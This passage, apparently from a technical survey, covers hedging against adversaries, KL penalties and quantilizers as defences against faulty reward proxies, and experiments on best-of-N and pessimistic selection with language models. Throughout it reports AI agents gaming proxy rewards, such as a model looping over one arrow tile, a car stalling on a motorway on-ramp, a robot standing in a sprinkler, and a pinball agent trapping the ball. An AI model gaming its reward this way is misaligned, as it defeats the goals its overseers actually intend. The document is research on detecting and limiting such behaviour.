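Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm analysed in 2006 how hard it is to compute the best probabilities to commit to. If there is only one attacker and the defender knows its payoffs, the defender can solve a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly, for each possible attack. Each program finds the probabilities that minimise the loss while making that attack the attacker's best choice, and the defender uses the best result. If the defender is unsure which of several types of attacker to expect, the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody is likely to find a fast exact method. Security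 agencies that use such games to schedule patrols face this difficulty.

Committing to a mixture is different from drawing an action and announcing it. If the guard flips the coin in public, the attacker learns where to go, which is the situation in the table's third column.

### Fooling a learner in every round

An opponent can exploit a predictable learner as easily as a predictable guard. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) considers a learner that chooses between A and B in each of T rounds, using advice from several experts, and then finds out which choice was right. Suppose one expert always recommends A and another always recommends B. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary who knows its algorithm can work out its next choice and make the other one right, so the learner is wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one of the two experts is right in each round, so the better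 one is wrong in at most half the rounds.

An algorithm called randomised weighted majority avoids this. It gives every expert a weight of 1 and follows each expert with a probability proportional to its weight. Whenever an expert is wrong, the algorithm multiplies that expert's weight by 1 − ε. If the best of N experts makes L mistakes, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most

(1 + ε)L + (ln N)/ε

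The bound for the deterministic version, which follows the weighted majority, is twice as large.

Suppose there are two experts and 10,000 rounds, and the better expert is wrong 1,000 times. With the best choice of ε, the randomised learner makes at most 1,053 mistakes on average. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 2,000. A learner that flips a fair coin each time makes about 5,000, because it ignores the experts. Coin-flipping is as good as any algorithm only if the better expert is wrong half the time.

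The guarantee again depends on what the adversary knows. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) allows the adversary to know the learner's probabilities for the coming round, but not the draw. An adversary who knew the draw could give the chosen action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1. With ten actions, the learner would choose its least-used action in at most a tenth of the rounds. Playing that action every round would have earned an average of at least 0.9 per round, while the learner earned nothing.

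Some learners can hedge without a random draw. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) describes a deterministic algorithm that outputs the weighted average of the experts' predictions instead of following one expert, so there is no random outcome for the adversary to discover. A learner can do this if it can announce a 50% forecast or divide a budget between two options, but not if it has to choose A or B.

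### An opponent who alters the reward

An opponent might be able to change a system's reward instead of predicting its actions. After the system chooses the probabilities of its actions, the opponent lowers the reward for the actions the system favours. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proved that regularizing a policy, which many developers already do for other reasons, prepares it for such an opponent.

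Besides the KL penalty, developers often use an entropy bonus, which favours policies that spread their probability widely. Husain and colleagues showed that a policy trained with either one is also optimal for a reward that an imaginary opponent has altered to leave the system as badly off as possible. The opponent incurs a penalty for changing the original reward. With an entropy bonus, this penalty grows exponentially as the opponent lowers a reward, which discourages large reductions far more than small ones.

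Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out exactly which changes the opponent can make. Let λ be the strength of a KL penalty, π₀ the base distribution, and Δ(a) the amount that the opponent subtracts from the reward for action a. The opponent can choose any Δ for which

the sum over all actions of π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1

The worst choice against a policy π is

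Δ(a) = λ · ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

The opponent takes reward away from actions that the policy has made more likely and has to add reward to those the policy has made less likely. The average reduction Δ under π equals the penalty, which is λ times the KL divergence.

No other permitted change lowers the system's average reward more. For any Δ, the average of Δ/λ under π, minus the KL divergence, equals the average under π of ln(π₀ · exp(Δ/λ)/π). Because the logarithm is concave, that average is at most the logarithm of the sum in the opponent's constraint, which is at most 0. So maximising the reward minus the penalty is the same as maximising the average reward that remains after the worst permitted change.

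Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. If the base distribution gives them equal probability and λ is 1, the best policy under the penalty takes the first action 57% of the time. The opponent's worst change lowers the first reward by 0.14 and raises the second by 0.16, which makes both actions worth 0.96.

| Policy | Average with the original reward | Average after the worst permitted change |
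|---|---|---|
| Always take the first action | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Take the first action 57% of the time | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Fair coin | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If both rewards were certain to be 0.96, the system could take either action every time and do equally well. The mixture is useful because the opponent can respond to the policy. If the system always took the first action, the opponent would cut that action's reward to 0.41.

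An entropy bonus of the same strength produces the same 57% policy but a much less useful guarantee, because Brekelmans and colleagues show that the opponent it implies can never lower a reward. In the example, that opponent would raise both rewards to 1.65, which is more than either action's original reward. Measuring the randomness against a uniform base distribution instead gives a more sensible 0.96.

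### Which errors the penalty covers

Any random policy is robust against some imaginary opponent, as Brekelmans and colleagues note, so the theorem doesn't establish that a KL penalty protects against the errors in real rewards. The opponent's constraint makes it possible to check particular errors, though. Suppose the proxy overrates each action by Δ(a), whether or not the constraint permits that change. Subtracting a constant from every Δ brings the change within the constraint, and it follows that the average true reward is at least

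V − λ · ln(sum of π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ))

where V is the policy's average proxy reward minus the penalty, or 0.96 in the example.

Suppose a proxy is right about everything except one output, which has a base probability of one in a million. With λ = 0.1, the second term is only 0.002 if the proxy overrates that output by 1 point, but 0.62 if it overrates it by 2 points. The penalty stops offsetting the error when the overrating exceeds about λ · ln(1,000,000), or 1.4 points. Making the output 1,000 times rarer raises that limit by only 0.7 points.

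A full reversal falls outside the constraint at any penalty strength, because V is never lower than the base policy's average and optimising a reversed reward always leaves the system below that average. In the earlier example of ten actions with a reversed ranking and λ = 10, V is 5.9 and the policy's actual average is 4.7. The weaker bound guarantees only 4.3.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book that covers practice up to 2026, says the KL penalty is still the most common way to prevent overoptimisation in RLHF, the usual method of tuning a language model on human judgements. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", because it limits how far the policy can follow a bad proxy but does not correct the proxy. The paper adds that some recent large-scale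 training has succeeded without a KL penalty, and it recommends correcting the reward itself.

One such correction uses an imaginary opponent for each reward estimate. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), the opponent replaces the developers' beliefs about an answer's reward with more pessimistic ones, and pays τ times the KL divergence between the two. The answer's effective reward is then

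−τ · ln(average of exp(−r/τ))

where the average is over the rewards r that the developers think possible. The more uncertain they are, the lower the effective reward.

If the ranking of the ten actions is equally likely to be right or reversed, and τ = 1, this formula gives the top-ranked action an effective reward of 1.7, because it may be worth only 1. The two middle actions are worth either 5 or 6, and each gets 5.4. A system that maximises effective reward would therefore take a middle action and would not need to randomise. This works only if the developers include a reversal among the possibilities. If they are certain that the ranking is right, the formula leaves it unchanged.

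Pessimism may also make the KL penalty unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained without the penalty hacked an ordinary reward model but not a pessimistically fine-tuned one.

### Raiffa's coin

Flipping a coin to choose between the middle two of the ten actions gives an average of 5.5 whether or not the ranking is reversed. Decision theorists have argued since 1961 about whether such a coin flip has any value to someone who doesn't know the odds.

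The argument began with Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes situations in which reasonable people deliberately make choices that no set of probabilities can explain. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a version of one of his examples. One box contains 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Another contains 100 balls, all green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A person bets on white, green or yellow, and wins $10 if a ball of that colour is drawn from its box. Many people choose white, which has a 49% chance of winning, even though either green or yellow must have a chance of at least 50%.

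In the same year, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that tossing a coin removes the unknown odds. The person bets on green if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whichever colour is drawn, there is a 50% chance that the person bet on it, compared with 49% for white. This is the matching-pennies strategy with the box as the opponent.

The objection to Raiffa's hedge is that once the coin lands on heads, the person holds a bet on green with odds as unknown as they were before the flip. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will then want to flip again or switch to white. The hedge therefore works only for people who can commit to accepting the result of the flip.

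Kuzmics and colleagues tested how much this matters. In some groups, subjects could choose a binding coin flip, which another participant carried out after drawing the balls. In other groups, they could only imagine flipping a coin. Some subjects also watched two short videos, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other the objection to it.

| Group | Chose white, no videos | Chose white, both videos | Chose the coin, no videos | Chose the coin, both videos |
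|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding coin available | 37% | 23% | 26% | 55% |
| Imaginary coin only | 45% | 58% | – | – |

Each percentage comes from between 54 and 60 people, so the rise from 45% to 58% could easily be due to chance. The gap between 23% and 58% is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the experimenters decided to test it only after seeing the data. This gap suggests that many people who understand the argument want a coin they can't overrule. Software can do the same job by drawing an action at random and carrying it out immediately.

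### Who moves after the coin lands

The coin's value also depends on what can change after the flip. Suppose an opponent controls which ball comes out of the second box.

| When the opponent chooses the colour | Chance of winning with the coin | Chance of winning with white |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 50% | 49% |
| After the flip, without seeing it | 50% | 49% |
| After seeing the flip | 0% | 49% |

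Economists get a similar result without a real opponent when they model people who assume the worst about unknown odds. They call whatever settles the facts "nature." Suppose the share of green balls could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If nature settles the share before the coin lands, the share is the same for heads and tails, and the chance of winning is 50%. If nature settles it afterwards, a pessimist assumes that only 30% of the balls are green after heads and only 30% are yellow after tails, and so puts the chance of winning at 30%.

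In the standard framework, which Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963, nature moves before the randomization is resolved. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, reverse this order because it rules out some plausible choices by people who dislike unknown odds. Saito, in *Preference for randomization*, also argues that economists shouldn't treat the two orders as equivalent.

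Akita and Nakamura (2025) go further in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, arguing that an early flip can make matters worse. They imagine a person who can bet that the temperature is at least 20°C in Athens, or make the same bet on Beijing, and who knows little about either city. Flipping a coin to choose the city still leaves the person with a bet at unknown odds, and they now have to think about two unfamiliar climates instead of one.

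*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) proposes an intermediate model, in which nature chooses a range of probabilities before the person acts and a probability within that range afterwards. Suppose the green share is either between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. A pessimist values a bet on green at 20%. The same pessimist values a coin flip between green and the other colour at 40%, because in either range one colour wins at least 60% of the time and the other at least 20%. The flip removes some of the uncertainty, but the pessimist still prefers white at 49%.

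These models describe preferences, and the experiments don't support them well. Kuzmics and colleagues report that subjects in several earlier studies did not care whether the flip came before or after the draw. In their own experiment the flip came after the draw, the order that favours the coin, and 23% still chose white after watching both videos.

Such preferences are also hard to measure, because experimenters often pay subjects for one randomly chosen decision, and that random choice can itself act as a hedge. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) found that about half of the subjects who disliked unknown odds treated all their decisions as a single gamble, while the other half considered each one separately.

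With a real box of balls, the coin can't affect the colours, so the true chance of winning is 50% in either order. A coin can't affect a sign error in a system's code either. Operators who don't know whether their objective is reversed could flip a coin to decide whether to optimise it or its opposite, and the average result would be the same whether or not the sign was wrong. That result might still be bad. With the gain of 1 and loss of 9 used earlier, the average is −4.

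An attacker who can predict the system's random number generator, or change the reward after learning which action the system has drawn, is in the same position as the opponent who sees the coin. To prevent this, the system has to make a new draw for every decision and keep each draw secret until the attacker can no longer react.

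## Experiments in gridworlds, games and simulators

In a simulated world, researchers can define both the true reward and the proxy, hide the true reward from the agent, and measure how much of it the agent earns. They can also repeat a run a hundred times. Several groups have used such worlds to test whether quantilizers or penalties for leaving a base policy limit the damage from a faulty proxy.

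### One corrupt tile among 25

Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilizing agent in a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from tile to tile and collects a reward at every step. The board had 25 tiles, of which one, two or four were goals with a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0, and empty tiles were worth 0.1.

The two competing agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. One took a random action 10% of the time, and the other chose its actions by soft-max. The quantilizer stayed on a tile drawn at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives average true rewards.

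| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, soft-max | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Any tile, chosen uniformly | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.224 |

(The last row follows from the tile values. The experiment had no such agent.)

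Random actions did little to help Q-learning, because the agent kept returning to the corrupt tile. Choosing any tile at random would have earned more true reward than either form of Q-learning, and with four goals the quantilizers earned roughly three times as much as random choice would have. This difference did not show in the observed rewards, which with four goals averaged about 0.92 for both the quantilizers and the first Q-learning agent.

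In theory, δ should be 0.8 when one tile in 25 is corrupt, but with one goal that setting earned only 0.049. Part of the reason is that the proof holds only if at least a fifth of the tiles pass the threshold. With four goals, exactly five tiles pass, one of them corrupt, and the guarantee is 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. With one goal, only two tiles pass, one of them corrupt, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

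But an even draw between two tiles should still average 0.45. The threshold shouldn't matter either. No tile has an observed reward between 0.2 and 0.8, so all three settings admit the same tiles. Over 100 runs, chance would typically shift the average by about 0.045, which could account for 0.378 but not for 0.133 or 0.049. The paper doesn't explain the gap. With δ = 0.2, the agent's observed reward averaged 0.838, less than the observed reward on either tile, so it must have spent about 13% of its time on other tiles. The program probably didn't behave exactly like the agent in the proof.

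The quantilizers' results also varied widely between runs. With four goals, the standard deviation of the true reward was between 0.32 and 0.39, compared with less than 0.001 for Q-learning. This is expected because each run draws one tile and keeps it. About four in five runs earn 0.9 per step and the rest earn nothing, which gives a standard deviation of 0.36.

An agent that drew a new tile every thousand steps would earn close to 0.72 in every run. It would also almost certainly visit the corrupt tile, since the chance of doing so is already 89% after ten draws. Redrawing therefore makes sense if harm builds up gradually, but not if a single visit is enough to cause a disaster.

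### Copying the best human games

Carey used human play as the base distribution. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked complete games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network to copy the players' moves in those games. Carey ran each quantilizer with five random seeds and compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the games and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the proxy.

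| Task | Human games | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill, short of the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

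The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. But in Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than the network that copied every game, so their advantage there came from copying people, not from selecting the best games. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01, which is outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 mentioned in the paper's description of its methods.

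Hopper suited the method because human players who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so ranking games by lean selected good ones. Hopper also had the most data, with 38 games in its top 1%, compared with nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network that learns from only four games may play badly even if those games are good.

The results for Video Pinball showed no clear trend as q changed, although in theory quantilization should have worked best there. It was the only game tested that met the condition for Taylor's guarantee, which is that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks learned from a sample of human play and copied it imperfectly.

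### Four simulators with a safe policy to return to

More recent experiments have mostly replaced the quantilizer's cut-off with a penalty for deviating from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere, so the correlation can disappear when an optimiser favours states and actions the base policy rarely visits.

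This is what went wrong in the traffic simulator described earlier. To raise average speed, the optimised car stopped permanently on a motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway then never had to slow down for merging cars, while everyone behind the stopped car waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation between speed and commuting time in ordinary traffic did not reveal the problem.

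The other three simulators had similar faults:

- An insulin controller's proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- A pandemic planner's proxy left out the political cost of its decisions.
- A tomato-watering robot could stand in a sprinkler, from which every plant appeared to be watered.

The researchers gave each simulator a sensible base policy. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the insulin policy imitated an expert-tuned controller, and the pandemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones governments had used. For the tomato robot, they trained a policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random to leave room for improvement.

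The experiments used two kinds of penalty. An action penalty compares the probabilities that the new policy and the base policy assign to each action, as the usual KL penalty does. An occupancy penalty compares how much time the two policies spend in each state. The difference matters in insulin dosing, where giving slightly too little at every step barely changes the action probabilities but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers estimated occupancy by training a second network to tell the two policies' states apart.

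The table shows median true rewards over five seeds, using the best version and strength of each penalty. Higher is better.

| Simulator | Proxy, no penalty | Base policy | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57,380 | −2,280 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −599,000 | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
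| Tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

If operators discover that their policy is harmful, going back to the base policy would achieve 98% of the best penalty's improvement in traffic, 95% in the insulin task and 90% in the pandemic (first two columns). The exception is the tomato robot, whose base policy was deliberately clumsy and which gets about half of its improvement from the penalty. Operators who have a safe base policy can therefore remove most of the harm by reverting to it, without tuning anything.

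### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The researchers chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which operators of a real system couldn't do. In the traffic simulator, the most effective occupancy penalty had a strength of 0.00004. At a quarter of that strength, the policy scored −54,350, hardly better than with no penalty. At half, the median score was a fairly good −1,350, but the results varied so widely between seeds that some runs must still have failed badly.

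A weak penalty can be worse than none. With the kind of occupancy penalty that later worked best, the tomato robot earned 0.5 at the weakest setting, compared with 2.4 without a penalty. Very strong penalties can fail too. In the insulin task, multiplying the best strength by five lowered the score from −47,500 to −113,300, well below the base policy's score. A stronger penalty ought to pull a policy back towards the base policy, so the occupancy estimates were probably at fault. *MONA* notes that the right strength is especially hard to judge if the people overseeing a system can't detect reward hacking.

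Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on tuning. Their agent maximises the worst-case bound given earlier for a proxy with correlation r, instead of subtracting a penalty from the proxy. They argue that the occupancy penalty has only a weak guarantee against an adversarially chosen reward.

The two guarantees turn out to be closely related. With p for the gain in average proxy reward, in standard deviations, and χ² for the departure from the base distribution, both become positive exactly when

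p² > (1 − r²) · χ²

so they agree on which policies are certain to improve on the base. They differ in how much improvement they promise. If r is 0.5 and p² and χ² are both 1, the newer formula guarantees a gain of 0.5 standard deviations of true reward and the older one 0.27. An agent that maximises the newer formula is maximising its actual worst case.

Liu and colleagues report that, in five environments, their method achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier method, and higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case result is unsurprising, because they trained their agents on worst-case reward. The average rewards are better evidence that the method helps when designers misjudge the correlation.

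### Agents that find the exploit first

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several ways to limit optimisation, including quantilizers and satisficers. A satisficer takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. Both methods are based on the idea that finding a reward hack should take more optimisation than finding the behaviour the designers want.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of nine gridworlds from 2017 into text for language models. In one of them, Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but its designers want it to complete laps. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the points alone, and the models quickly learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Models of the two largest sizes scored about 22 on this proxy reward and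 about 0 on the hidden true reward, for which completing laps would have earned nearly 50.

The models never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. A quantilizer that drew from these models' own attempts would have had the same problem, because it can't select behaviour that never appears in its base distribution.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried adding randomness through an entropy bonus. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models settled on the same exploits, and with 0.1 they wrote incoherent text and their rewards collapsed. The agents in Laidlaw and colleagues' four simulators also had small entropy bonuses, but they still hacked their proxy rewards without a penalty.

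The bonus randomises individual tokens, but completing a lap requires a series of unusual moves. If a strategy takes ten moves in a row, each of which the model would make 10% of the time, random sampling finds it about once in 10 billion attempts. Everitt and colleagues' quantilizer avoided this problem by choosing a destination at random and then going all the way to it.

A better base would help more. Without training on the task, the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 48 points of true reward. GPT-5-mini, also untrained, fell into the back-and-forth loop and earned 13. Random draws from Qwen's behaviour would usually produce laps, while draws from GPT-5-mini's would often produce the exploit.

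A good score doesn't make a model a trustworthy base, though. In another gridworld, the agent can cross a tile that may shut it down, and it must not avoid the interruption to score well on the hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well only because it misidentified the tile as an item to collect. Its behaviour could change once it correctly identified what the tile did.

### Reversed proxies and dangerous bases

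The proxies in these experiments were all reasonable guides to ordinary behaviour that failed under optimisation, which is the case that quantilizers and penalties are designed for. None of them was reversed. If the proxy in the four-goal gridworld were reversed, so that every tile with a true reward of r appeared to be worth 1 − r, the quantilizer would exclude all four goals and choose among the other 21 tiles, for an average true reward of about 0.095. A uniform choice would still average 0.224.

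Mistakes in the gridworld also do little damage. The quantilizer visits every tile, including the corrupt one, before it makes its random choice, and it loses at most 0.9 points per step while on the corrupt tile. If that tile destroyed the agent or its surroundings, the damage would happen before the random choice. An agent in such a world would need to learn about the tiles from demonstrations or a simulator.

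The biggest gap in these experiments is that none used a dangerous base policy. Carey's players were trying to play well, and the insulin policy copied a controller that experts had tuned for patients' safety. If players had used the bumper trick in four of the 380 pinball games, and those four had the highest scores, the 0.01-quantilizer would have learned almost entirely from games that used the trick. It would have done worse than a network that copied all 380.

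If a base policy is dangerous, penalising departures from it would preserve the danger. Laidlaw and colleagues judge reward hacking against the base policy, so a worse base makes their test easier to pass. If the insulin base policy had scored −599,000, as the optimised policy did, a new policy that scored −500,000 would have passed, even though it would have been nearly seven times as bad for the patient as the controller the researchers actually used.

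## Experiments with language models and imperfect reward models

A language model has a built-in base distribution, because anyone can sample any number of answers from it without using a reward. The simplest way to apply a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N answers to the same question and returns the one with the highest score.

### How N sets the strength of optimisation

When N = 1, the reward model has no influence, because best-of-N returns a random draw from the base. The reward model's influence grows with N. An answer's rank is the fraction of the base's answers that it outscores. The answer that best-of-N returns has an average rank of N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for one draw, 0.8 for four and 0.99 for 99. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 nats for N = 10.

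The quantilizer closest to best-of-N has q = 1/N, and the 1/q bound on harm applies to both methods. However, the quantilizer samples only from the top 1/N of the ranking, while the probabilities under best-of-N rise smoothly towards the top. With N = 10, about 35% of best-of-N's answers come from outside the top tenth.

Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly, except that the top-scoring 5% are worthless. Every other answer's true reward equals its rank.

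| N | Best-of-N | Quantilizer with q = 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain draw) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

Best-of-N does best with four answers and does worse than a plain draw with 14 or more. The quantilizer does better than best-of-N when each is at its best setting, but it has less margin for error, because at q = 5% it returns only worthless answers.

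### Four courses for the true reward

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse how the average true reward changes as N grows. They predict this change by checking whether a higher score still means a better answer at the top and bottom of the ranking.

| Among the lowest-scored answers | Among the highest-scored answers | True reward as N grows |
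|---|---|---|
| Higher score, better answer | Higher score, better answer | Rises throughout |
| Higher score, better answer | Higher score, worse answer | Rises, then falls |
| Higher score, worse answer | Higher score, better answer | Falls, then rises |
| Higher score, worse answer | Higher score, worse answer | Falls from the start |

The average true reward changes direction at most once as N grows if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. The theorem behind this table is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the lowest-scored 90% of answers are worth 0, the next 9.9% are worth 1, the next 0.099% are worth 0 and the top 0.001% are worth 1. The average true reward is then 0.10 for a plain draw, 0.95 at N = 50, 0.10 again at N = 10,000 and 0.99 at N = 500,000, so it changes direction twice.

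Predictions based on the two ends of the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose the true reward climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest-scored tenth of answers and then declines steadily to 0. The average drops from 0.5 for a plain draw to 0.37 for the better-scored of two answers, although the table predicts that best-of-N should help at first. This happens because a plain draw already covers the whole ranking, and over most of it a higher score means a lower true reward. Best-of-N can therefore do harm from the first extra sample even when the reward model ranks the very worst answers correctly.

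Khalaf and colleagues conclude that the unmodified base model is the best policy when the true reward falls from the start, but this holds only among rules that favour high scores. If the reward model ranks answers in exactly the reverse of their true order, returning the *lowest*-scored of four answers gives an average true rank of 0.8, versus 0.5 for a single random draw. Operators who have measured the decline have enough information to try this.

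### Finding the stopping point

Khalaf and colleagues' program for choosing N, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with two scores each, one from the reward model and one from a judge that the operators trust more but can't afford to use every time. It converts the reward model's scores to ranks and finds the N at which the average of

r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1)

over all ranks is zero, where r(u) is the judge's score for an answer of rank u. This is the point at which one more sample stops helping. In the example with a worthless top 5%, the solution is 3.9, which rounds to 4.

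HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and λ = 0 gives a plain random draw, whatever the value of N. Another variant draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of answers. Its KL divergence from the base is within 0.007 nats of the divergence of the ideal KL-penalised policy with the same average proxy reward, which is impractical to sample from directly.

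In the first experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward, except among the top-scored answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. When 5% of answers were affected, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N for N of about 50 or more.

The second experiment used faults that arose on their own. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers. Small reward models with 44 million parameters then learned from these labels. In half of the set-ups, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong. They tested the small models on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning N or λ reached the peak and avoided the later drop. The tuning relied on the true reward, as it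 had in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulators.

### Pessimistic selection

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already found that best-of-N eventually overoptimises. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* explains that this happens because a larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain one the reward model badly overrates.

A short calculation shows how large that danger can be. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers is ε. An answer that the base model gives with probability 1/N could be overrated by √N · ε without raising the root-mean-square error above ε, and a sample of N answers will include it about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.05 and N = 100, the reward model could overrate that answer by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper proves that best-of-N's worst-case loss grows as √N, up to logarithmic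 factors.

Its alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each job its own setting. It draws N answers and gives each a weight of

max(0, (score − c)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty and the algorithm chooses the cut-off c so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the answers in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the cut-off is 0.8. Answers below it never appear, and those above it become up to ten times as likely as under the base. This is a quantilizer with a sloping top, in which probabilities rise gradually from the cut-off instead of jumping. A larger N makes the sampling more exact without making the selection any more aggressive.

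The researchers compared the pessimistic method with best-of-N on school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table lists the percentage change in accuracy relative to an ordinary sample from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, first for best-of-N and then for the pessimistic method.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
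|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, choosing the highest-scored of 8,192 answers (best-of-N) on GSM8K was worse than choosing one at random. The pessimistic method removed that loss but gained almost nothing over the random answer. It did better than best-of-N in eight of the 12 comparisons and was never more than one point behind, although many of the differences are not statistically significant. The researchers also used the best β they found but kept N at 8,192, which favours the pessimistic method.

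Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this method is too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers equally, including unusually good ones. Their alternative, which they call caution, penalizes each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it trained on. Caution subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest result.

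They tested it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the results on the table's other two benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks), show whether caution transfers. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
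|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model and caution | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, selecting answers with the reward model left almost none correct. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best on BigBench-Hard and MATH-500, and on GSM8K it scored within about a point of combining the two methods. So most of the benefit came from avoiding unusual answers, which randomly sampling an answer from the model also mostly does.

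In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 answers to a question about laundry was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and caution moved it down to 996th place. In another, about a pet shop, caution raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Familiarity is a good guide when the language model's usual answers are good, but it doesn't show whether the reward model has the right sign, since a reversed reward model could give high scores to bad answers that look ordinary.

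### Five outputs and two faulty proxies

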